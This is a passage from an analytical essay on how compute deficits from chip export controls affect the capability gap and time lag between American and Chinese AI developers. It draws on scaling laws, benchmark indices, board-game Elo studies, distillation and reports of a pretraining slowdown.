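Chinese developers are in a much better position than this follower, because their spending also grows. By the same calculus, the loss gap between any two developers shrinks whenever r^α is greater than ln b / ln a, where b and a are the yearly growth factors of the leader's and follower's effective compute. Suppose training runs differed by as much as McGuire's production figures and the leader's effective compute grew 14-fold a year, while the follower's grew about 8.9-fold. Then ln b / ln a would be 1.2, and r^α is already 1.6 at a ratio of 20, so the loss gap would shrink throughout.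 If the leader began at 10^26 FLOP, the loss gap would fall from 0.059 to 0.037 in two years. Over the same period, the ECI gap would rise from 12 points to 15, and the leader's time horizon would go from 3.9 times the follower's to 5.9 times. So whether the follower appears to catch up depends on the measure, even when the compute ratio more than doubles.

Gundlach and colleagues offer thin evidence for convergence. They compared the MMLU-Pro scores of the best model sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price, and found that the gap had narrowed quickly since 2023–2024. But the price customers pay for a model doesn't show what a developer can train on a small budget. To study training budgets, they had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, although developers can improve a small model by distillation or by training it on more text. By this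 measure, the gap seemed constant or growing. Their theory predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 neither contradicts nor supports it. They call the data inconclusive.

### "Meek" and "mighty" measures

A year later Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the earlier paper, examined whether the argument holds for measures other than loss. They consider any measure P that is a smooth function of training compute and never falls as compute rises. Such a measure is meek if, for every starting budget C₀ and every pair of growth factors b > a > 1,

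P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A leader whose compute grows exponentially faster still has no lasting advantage on that measure. Every other such measure is "mighty", meaning the gap may settle at a constant or grow without limit.

The first of the paper's two main results is a proof that every measure with an upper bound is meek. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off at some ceiling as compute rises. The leader and the follower climb the same curve at different speeds, and both approach the same ceiling.

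The second result covers measures without an upper bound. If growth is regular enough, such a measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two budgets are t × log b + log C₀ and t × log a + log C₀. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in a measure that grows like log log C settles at a fixed size and never closes.

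The condition for the capability gap to disappear depends on whether the compute ratio is constant or growing. If the ratio stays at 16, the leader is always four doublings ahead, so the gap disappears if the capability gained per doubling eventually falls to zero. If the ratio grows exponentially, the leader's advantage in doublings grows in proportion to n, the number it has made so far. The gap then disappears only if the capability gained per doubling falls faster than 1/n.

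| Value of each further doubling | Example | Gap at a constant ratio | Gap at an exponentially growing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls faster than 1/n | Loss, score on a fixed test | Disappears | Rises, then disappears |
| Falls like 1/n | log log C | Disappears | Settles at a constant |
| Falls more slowly than 1/n, towards zero | Square root of log C | Disappears | Widens |
| Stays the same | ECI | Constant | Widens |
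| Rises | Time horizon in hours | Widens | Widens |

A government that keeps a rival at a fixed fraction of its own compute therefore gets a lasting gap on fewer measures than one that keeps shrinking that fraction. Fogelson and colleagues show that the same measures are meek even if the leader's compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, although convergence then takes longer. That matters for their theory because exponential growth may end. Frontier training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and companies could cut back sharply if revenue disappoints.

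### The same skill can fall on both sides

Classifying a measure is hard because one skill usually has several natural measures. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding model. One checks the model's work at regular intervals and wants each piece to be correct. The share of correct pieces cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap model will eventually be about as good for her as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can finish with tolerable reliability. Task length has no ceiling, and the more expensive model stays better for him.

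A simple model of long tasks connects the two. If each step of a task fails independently with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task, then the longest task a model can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose the leader fails on 1% of steps and the follower on 1.54%, the same ratio as their reducible losses at r = 16. At that success rate, the leader can complete tasks of about 69 steps and the follower about 45. If better models make both error rates ten times lower, the gap in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.54 percentage points to 0.054, while the gap in task length grows from 24 steps to about 240.

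Engineers who run critical systems count reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The leader keeps its advantage on this scale too, because the number of nines rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The model of long tasks explains why time horizons might follow a power law, but not the size of the exponent. If the error per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, the horizon's exponent would be 0.155. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 0.454, about three times as high, so either errors on real tasks fall faster than average loss or the work is poorly described as a series of independent steps.

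The time horizon may not be a mighty measure. As a check on their power law, Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve with diminishing returns. Taken literally, that curve approaches a finite maximum, which would make the time horizon bounded and therefore meek. The two curves are nearly indistinguishable over the range of the data but have opposite long-run implications, so claims about whether a gap eventually closes depend largely on the choice of formula.

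### Would convergence come soon enough to matter?

A theorem about the limit says nothing about the next ten years. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised projection in which a leader and a follower with a fixed budget both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader follows METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, with the time horizon doubling every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their formulas imply the following for tasks that take a person four hours:

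| Start of year | Gap in success rate | Leader's time horizon divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 (roughly the peak) | 47 percentage points | 13 |
| 2030 | 32 percentage points | 38 |
| 2035 | 3 percentage points | over 500 |

The gap in success rate would eventually close, but the leader would still have a large advantage for most of a decade. The gap would peak and close sooner if the trend were faster, and later if the tasks were harder. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the leader stayed ahead longer when a model had to answer more MMLU questions correctly in a row.

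An advantage that lasts several years may be all that a government wants from export controls. But we can't use the theory of meek models to judge whether the controls are working now, because a widening gap in 2026 and a narrowing one are both consistent with eventual convergence.

### What if better methods don't spread?

The follower in these models catches up because it gets the same improvements in hardware and methods as everyone else. Chip controls directly limit its hardware improvements by stopping Chinese companies from buying the chips that make each FLOP cheaper. Whether it gets the improvements in methods depends on whether knowledge spreads.

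Cutting the follower off from better methods would delay convergence far more than cutting it off from better hardware. Late in the process, the leader's reducible loss is negligible, so the loss gap nearly equals the follower's reducible loss. With the growth factors above, the gap then halves every 3.3 years if the follower gets both kinds of progress, every 4.3 years if it gets only better methods, and every 13 years if it gets only better hardware.

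Methods may spread less freely than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They expect new methods to reach other developers mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

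Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field made compute 7.5 times more effective between their first period, which ends in September 2023, and their last, which begins in July 2024. On average, this is slightly faster than the 2.8-fold yearly progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume. However, the estimated gain was already 7.8-fold by the middle period. This could mean that shared progress stalled in 2024, but the estimates are noisy and exclude reasoning models.

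Fogelson and colleagues reply that partial secrecy only slows convergence. As long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the gap on a bounded measure still closes over time. That is correct, but the gap on other measures can still widen. If the leader's private methods improve 20% a year faster than the follower's, a constant 16-fold lead in physical compute becomes a 40-fold lead in effective compute after five years, and the ECI gap grows from 11 points to 14.

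Even methods that everyone shares can favor the leader. Some improvements raise the scaling exponent, so they save proportionally more compute in a large training run than in a small one. An improvement that raises the exponent by a tenth for both developers turns a 16-fold difference in physical compute into a difference equivalent to 21-fold under the old method. In that case, equal access to knowledge would not keep the effective ratio constant. (Whether AI systems that do research would speed up the leader's methods further is a separate matter.)

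### Contests reward being ahead

The outcome of a contest depends on performance relative to the opponent, so a small absolute advantage can be decisive if it wins most of the time. The best experimental evidence on this comes from board games.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself, and varied network size, training length and board size (from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9). He saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training, had them play one another, and calculated an Elo rating for each. On the Elo scale, which is used in chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added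 about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games.

Jones notes that a much simpler game has the same property. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with r times as much compute wins with probability r/(r + 1), which is two thirds for r = 2 and 94% for r = 16 (compared with 97% from his Elo slope). Because the probability depends only on the ratio, a constant ratio gives a constant advantage in this kind of contest, even if both players' compute grows a thousandfold.

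The advantage lasts until the players approach perfect play, after which more compute cannot help. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and column, so the same compute ratio gives an advantage for longer in a more complex contest. A later study of AlphaZero, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

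More compute does not always make a better player. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and the African game Oware, networks improved with size up to a point and then got worse. Late-game positions are unusually common in these two games, and the largest networks learned them better at the expense of the early positions that decide the outcome. Oware players reached higher ratings with different training settings, so the decline reflected a poor use of compute rather than a limit of the game. A leader in compute can therefore waste part of its advantage through poor training settings.

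The value of extra compute depends on the opponent, as chess shows. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a cheap smartphone can now defeat any human champion, so a larger computer adds almost nothing against people, though it still helps a great deal against the smartphone. Two countries whose AI systems compete directly are in the position of the two computers. To the extent that military AI, one of BIS's stated concerns, resembles a game between computers, a constant compute ratio would preserve an American advantage even while benchmark scores converge.

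The resemblance is limited because war has no fixed rules or board, one side's strengths may not match up with the other's, and Elo ratings lose their meaning when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But an opponent in a real conflict can look for situations that the weaker model handles badly, and Gundlach and colleagues give this as a reason small differences in loss could have large effects.

Some rewards depend on rank alone. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores best, the leader wins it however small its margin. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their theory does not cover such cases, because the reward depends on several developers' capabilities at once.

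### When crossing a threshold is what matters

For other capabilities, it matters mostly whether a model has them at all. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a better model adds comparatively little to the danger. The relevant question is then whether the follower has reached that threshold, rather than how much worse its model is.

Pilz and colleagues describe how such capabilities spread. As methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, each developer can train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect, and more developers can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Large investors reach a given level first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell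 from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The leaders had better classifiers by then, but their lead did not stop others from reaching 93%.

For a threshold of this kind, a compute deficit can only delay the follower, whether the ratio is constant or growing. Suppose the capability requires 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. A follower with a sixteenth of that amount will reach the threshold after four more doublings of its effective compute. Improvements in the leader's models in the meantime don't change the date. Fogelson and colleagues likewise say that export controls delay the follower on bounded measures and can sustain a gap only where unbounded performance matters.

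The delay is valuable if somebody uses it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could look for dangerous capabilities in their own models first and use those models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design. Even after a developer crosses the threshold, the number of attacks it can run at once still depends on its compute.

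To keep a follower below a threshold permanently, a government would have to stop the follower's effective compute from growing. If methods become 2.8 times more efficient each year and the follower has access to them, its physical compute would have to fall by 64% every year. Chip controls have only slowed the growth of China's compute, and a developer whose compute grows slowly still eventually crosses every fixed threshold.

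## How many months behind does a given compute deficit put a developer?

A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should be about a year behind, if both use equally good methods and the leader keeps growing at its recent rate. The best Chinese models have been only about seven months behind the best American ones. The shorter lag could be explained by a smaller compute gap between individual training runs, distillation, benchmarks that understate the lag, or unusually fast algorithmic progress. How much a further loss of chips would increase the lag depends on which explanation is right.

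### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g_C each year, and algorithmic progress makes each FLOP go further by a factor of g_A. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of g_C × g_A a year. The follower has 1/r of the leader's compute and learns every new method at once, so its effective compute is also 1/r of the leader's. The time lag is the number of years since the leader's effective compute was that low:

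(g_C × g_A)^lag = r

Taking logarithms gives

lag = ln(r) / (ln g_C + ln g_A)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, so g_C = 5. For r = 16, the lag depends on algorithmic progress as follows:

| Yearly algorithmic progress (g_A) | Lag at a 16-fold deficit |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 10 months |
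| 20-fold | 7 months |

Researchers disagree about the value of g_A. A common assumption is 3, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates roughly 20 for developers catching up to a level others have already reached.

With g_C = 5 and g_A = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. A 16-fold compute deficit is four doublings, so it puts the follower about twelve months behind. Each further halving of the follower's compute adds about three months, and a two-year lag would require a 225-fold deficit.

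The scaling exponent does not appear in the formula because the follower matches one of the leader's old models when it has as much effective compute as the leader had when it trained that model, however much capability that compute produces. At r = 16, weaker returns to compute (an exponent of 0.057 rather than 0.155) bring the follower's reducible loss much closer to the leader's, but the lag is twelve months in both cases.

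Returns to compute affect the lag indirectly, through estimates of g_A. A 16-fold compute deficit lowers a developer's score by 11 ECI points, which the frontier gains in about nine months at its recent pace. With the lower slope from Llama 3.1, the lag is about seven months. The formula also implies a shorter lag in this case, because if compute contributed less to the same rise in scores, methods must have contributed more, which makes g_A higher.

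The lag also depends on how fast the leader is progressing. If the leader's compute only doubled each year, with g_A still at 3, a 16-fold deficit would put the follower 19 months behind instead of 12.

The lag can also depend on whether it is counted back to when the leader was at the follower's current level or forward to when the follower will reach the leader's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* focuses on the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, which depends on the follower's growth rather than the leader's. If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's rose as fast as the ratio in McGuire's chip production figures, from 20 to 50 in two years, the follower's effective compute would grow about 9.5-fold a year. A follower with a 16-fold deficit would then be at the level the leader had reached twelve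 months earlier, but would need fifteen months to reach the leader's current level.

### If methods take time to spread

Followers do not really learn every method at once. If each method reaches the follower d years late, the lag becomes

lag = (ln(r) + d × ln g_A) / (ln g_C + ln g_A)

With the same growth rates, a six-month delay adds about two and a half months to the lag. In the worst case, the follower's methods are as old as the leader's model that it has just matched. Algorithmic progress then doesn't help it catch up, and a 16-fold deficit puts it 21 months behind, as in the top row of the table.

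The evidence suggests delays of months rather than years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But some methods save more compute in larger runs, so they still favour the leader after other developers adopt them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a handful of these methods may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

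### Which ratio belongs in the formula?

The published compute ratios range from about 3 to 50, largely because they compare different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Why America Wins* that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five. The same essay puts Google's share at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%.

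The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, uses a ratio of 16. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes this as the ratio of the top American laboratories' compute to that of the Chinese ones, including chips they rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI policy, describes it as a ratio between the two countries. Only a ratio between laboratories can go into the formula unadjusted.

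Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with 1.5 × 10^25 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24, though it labels the first two estimates speculative. The table converts each compute ratio into months, using 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

| Source | What it compares | Ratio | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country, end of 2025 | 3 | 5 months |
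| Epoch AI | Training runs of GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | National shares of advanced chips, 2024 | 5 | 7 months |
| AI Futures Project | Google's chips and DeepSeek's | 15 | 12 months |
| Epoch AI | Training runs of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 12 months |
| IFP | Top American and Chinese laboratories | 16 | 12 months |
| McGuire | Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2025 | 20 | 13 months |
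| McGuire | Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2027 | 50 | 17 months |

McGuire's ratios are the least suitable for explaining today's lag. They leave out the American chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented, and new chips affect models only after they are installed and used for training. His figures are more useful as a warning of how chip stocks will change if China loses its other sources.

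The growth rate and the compute ratio also have to describe the same kind of training run. Fivefold growth is an estimate for the largest training runs in the world, which do not always produce the best models. By Epoch AI's figures, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew only about threefold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, with g_A = 3, a run 16 times smaller than GPT-5's would imply a lag of 21 months.

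### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on the ECI, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a more recent Epoch AI comparison that put Z.AI's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

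Under the same growth assumptions, a seven-month lag corresponds to an effective compute deficit of 15^(7/12), or about fivefold. The shortest and longest lags correspond to deficits of 2.5-fold and 24-fold. The real deficit probably didn't change that much, and part of the variation comes from the timing of releases. Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, about five months after OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.8. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored no higher in November and December, so the lag for a new Chinese model reached seven and a half months by December because time had passed.

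Other organisations get similar averages but disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks. It estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

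### Why is the measured lag shorter than a year?

One proposed explanation is that the United States divides its chips among more companies. The AI Futures Project cites this to explain why China is only three to six months behind through 2028 in its scenario, despite a fivefold national deficit. It assumes that from 2026 China would gather chips equal to 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20%. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which the formula converts to a lag of two or three months.

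This can't explain the lags measured so far. By the group's own figures, Google had a fifth of America's advanced chips, while DeepSeek had about a fifteenth of China's. Judging by DeepSeek, China's chips were spread more thinly than America's, so the ratio of Google's chips to DeepSeek's was larger than the ratio of America's to China's. If IFP's figure of 16 compares laboratories, the concentration predicted in the scenario for 2026 has not happened either.

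A better explanation is that developers' training runs can differ less in compute than their chip stocks do. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. If the leader spends a tenth of its compute on its flagship model and the follower spends three tenths, a 16-fold gap in total compute becomes about a fivefold gap between the two runs. The follower then has less compute left for experiments and for serving users.

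The estimates for individual runs only partly support this. Qwen3-Max used about a quarter of GPT-5's training compute, as the explanation requires. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth, yet it reached almost the same ECI score as Qwen3-Max, less than seven months after o3. The formula predicts a lag of a year. Unless the compute estimates are badly wrong, something besides training compute must have helped Moonshot.

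Some of the difference may come from how researchers measure the lag. DeepSeek presents V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but The Decoder reports that it performed closer to the older GPT-5 in CAISI's private tests. It nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did much worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, so an index with many mathematics problems would make the lag look shorter.

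Release dates bias the estimate in the same direction. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A lag of nine months would correspond to an effective deficit of almost a factor of eight. If CAISI is right that public benchmarks overstate Chinese models' progress by another month or so, the factor is between nine and ten, which removes most of the discrepancy with 16. But both adjustments are rough, and CAISI's result covers only one model.

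### How much does distillation recover?

IFP attributes the shorter lag to distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP first calculates a lead of about 13 months from the 16-fold ratio and the historical relationship between compute and capability. This is close to the twelve months above and would follow from effective compute growing 13-fold a year instead of 15-fold. IFP then estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

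Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute deficit, halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the deficit. By halving the lag, distillation reduces an effective deficit from 16-fold to fourfold, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

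Distillation saves compute because the American company has already done the search for solutions, and a model that learns from those solutions can skip many of the failed attempts that RL involves. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend more than half of their compute on RL and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. It also cites a result of the kind IFP relied on, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

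That experiment shows that a strong model can improve a small one with little compute, but not how much compute distillation saves a company trying to approach the frontier. The fourfold estimate may also be too high. If a follower would otherwise use half its compute for RL, and distillation made all of that unnecessary, it would save a factor of two. To save a factor of four, distillation would have to replace three quarters of the follower's compute, including some of what it uses for pretraining or experiments.

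Some observers think that distillation matters much less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that developers mostly use distillation to process and refine existing data, and finds that the campaigns Anthropic documented likely had very mixed effects. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. If distillation were worth four times as many chips, ByteDance should be about six months behind a rival that has equal compute and still distils. Outsiders can't test this because they don't know how much compute each company has.

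ChinaTalk argues that IFP's figure understates China's total gain from following. It calls this wider advantage "drafting", a term from cycling. Besides learning the leader's methods or stealing its weights, a follower can buy the datasets and RL environments (collections of tasks with automatic scoring) that American companies used, sometimes months later and far more cheaply. These gains also reduce the effective deficit, but blocking distillation wouldn't remove them.

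IFP and the AI Futures Project thus reach similar lags for different reasons. In IFP's analysis, China's compute deficit is large but distillation partly offsets it, while in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deficit between the leading projects is small. If American companies blocked all distillation of their models, the lag would eventually return to 13 months on IFP's figures. It would change much less in the AI Futures scenario, although that scenario also has China stealing algorithmic secrets and model weights.

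American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk says companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the actions it takes on a customer's computer, so it is harder to stop others from distilling programming skills. Tom's Hardware expects the combined pressure on distillation and rented chips to extend the lag to as much as nine months.

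### What it takes to attribute the lag to compute

Each advantage or disadvantage multiplies the follower's effective compute, so their logarithms add up:

lag × (ln g_C + ln g_A) = ln(compute ratio) + ln(leader's advantage in methods) − ln(follower's gain from distillation and other help)

We can observe only the lag with any confidence. If American methods are twice as efficient as Chinese ones, for example, that difference adds three months to the lag, so distillation must recover about eight months instead of five to leave the observed seven.

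An analyst who attributes the lag to compute has to assume that the compute ratio is accurate and includes smuggled and rented chips. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, US officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and the company's report on the model doesn't say which chips it used. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) group smuggled compute with distillation as capabilities that China derives from the United States. That grouping suits their question of how China would fare if American companies slowed down, but a measure of returns to compute should include smuggled chips in the ratio and treat distillation as a separate cause.

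The analyst also has to assume that the lag would vanish if compute were equal, but a company can be behind for reasons that have nothing to do with chips. Epoch AI's table gives xAI's Grok 3 an ECI score of 138.7 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, while DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, scores 139.3 with 4 × 10^24. On compute alone, the formula would put Grok 3 about 20 months ahead. R1 is a reasoning model, which explains some of its advantage.

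Export controls account for only part of the lag, because China would have less compute even without them. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent around a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If they had spent the same amount without the controls, they would have had 1.6 times as much compute and been about two months less behind. The effect is larger if being able to buy the best chips would have led them to spend more, and it has probably grown as the rules have tightened.

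The explanations in this table all reproduce a lag of about seven months, but they imply different losses if the follower's compute is halved again, so the forecast depends on which one an analyst chooses.

| Why the lag is seven months | Extra lag if the follower's compute halves |
|---|---|
| The deficit between training runs is only fivefold | 3 months |
| The deficit is 16-fold, and distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by 3.3 | 3 months |
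| The deficit is 16-fold, and distillation always recovers the same share of the lag | about 2 months |
| The deficit is 16-fold, and methods improve 20-fold a year | about 2 months |
| Followers can copy any model within seven months, whatever their compute | none |

The bottom row is an extreme case because it would require distillation to reproduce everything a leading model can do. The Reuters review in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* concludes that distillation can't do this or remove the need for advanced chips. In the fourth row, an analyst who uses the 20-fold rate shouldn't subtract distillation again, because the models researchers use to measure catch-up progress may already have benefited from it.

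Measuring the lag after a sudden cut in compute would help to choose between the rows, but only if nothing else that affects the lag changed at about the same time. In the autumn of 2026, the US government restricted chip rentals within weeks of Anthropic and OpenAI introducing new measures against distillation. If Chinese models are nine or ten months behind by late 2027, either policy or both could have caused the increase.

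## Has pretraining stopped paying, and would that weaken chip controls?

There is little evidence that scaling up pretraining has stopped improving models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the model before it because RL had become a more efficient way to improve models, and a year later the company went back to larger training runs. A plateau in pretraining would weaken chip controls only if developers had no other good uses for their compute, or if those uses ran well on chips that China can get.

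### What a plateau could mean

The scaling law with an exponent of 0.155 predicts a reducible loss of 0.100 at 10^26 FLOP and 0.070 at 10^27. Someone who says that pretraining has hit a wall may mean any of the following:

- Returns diminish along the known curve. A run of 10^27 FLOP reaches 0.070, as predicted, but this is a smaller gain than the previous tenfold increase brought.
- Returns have fallen below the curve. The same run reaches only 0.085, for example.
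- Companies have a better use for the compute. The run would reach 0.070, but nobody carries it out, because RL improves the model more for the same money.

Estimates of how much capability a developer loses by having less compute already account for the diminishing returns that the scaling curve predicts. If returns to pretraining have fallen below that curve, a developer with few chips loses less from a small pretraining run than those estimates imply. If companies have instead found a better use for compute, the return to pretraining is unchanged, and a developer with few chips also lacks compute for the new use.

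### The reports of late 2024

According to Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported in November 2024 that leading laboratories were getting diminishing returns from larger training runs. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) reports that, according to OpenAI insiders, Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4, did not reliably outperform it. In the Reuters report, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early advocate of scaling, said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

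Hu and Tong reported that hardware fails more often in large runs and that power was short. These obstacles make compute harder to obtain and use, but they don't change what a completed run achieves. Hu and Tong also reported that developers had used up all the easily accessible data, which would affect the results of a completed run. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* also cited the shortage of data, and added that synthetic data, which the laboratories generate themselves, had not yet produced a breakthrough.

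In a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. His argument is about a shortage of data, and it doesn't imply that extra compute would improve models less if a developer had enough text to go with it.

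By the Chinchilla equation, a shortage of text would be hard to notice at first but severe later. When a developer divides its compute well between model size and training text, about 46% of the reducible loss comes from having too few parameters and 54% from having too little text. If the text runs out, more compute can only make the model larger, which reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The first tenfold increase in compute then removes 25% of the reducible loss, instead of the 30% possible with enough text. The next removes 15% of what remains, and the one after that 8%.

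It would also help the follower, because the leader runs out of text first. Suppose the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and has just reached the limit. The follower's reducible loss is 54% higher. Once both have increased their compute 16-fold, it is only 39% higher, and after another 16-fold increase, 18%. (These figures assume that neither developer gains anything from repeating text or from synthetic data.)

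### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*, said the company spread the run over several clusters because no single one had enough chips. Customers paid $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of the smaller GPT-4o.

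GPT-4.5 disappointed people. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which he calls "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-4.5 did at least as well as one estimate of the scaling trend predicted. tmychow fitted a relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark performance to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, and used it to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be.

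The ECI scores are less favourable. GPT-4.5 scores 11 points more than GPT-4, slightly above the 9 points expected from ten times more compute. But OpenAI's methods had also improved over almost two years. If methods became three times more efficient each year, GPT-4.5 had about 90 times GPT-4's effective compute and should have gained about 18 points, or 14 with the lower slope from Llama 3.1. Measurement error could explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI gives GPT-4 an interval of 115 to 133. Some of the usual yearly progress also comes from post-training, which OpenAI had not yet combined with a model of this size. The much larger pretraining run therefore still produced a much better model, but the returns may have been somewhat below the curve.

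The comparison with reasoning models explains the disappointment better. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scores 5 points more than GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's compute, or roughly a third of GPT-4.5's. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer points out that another step of that size would have required about 10^27 FLOP.

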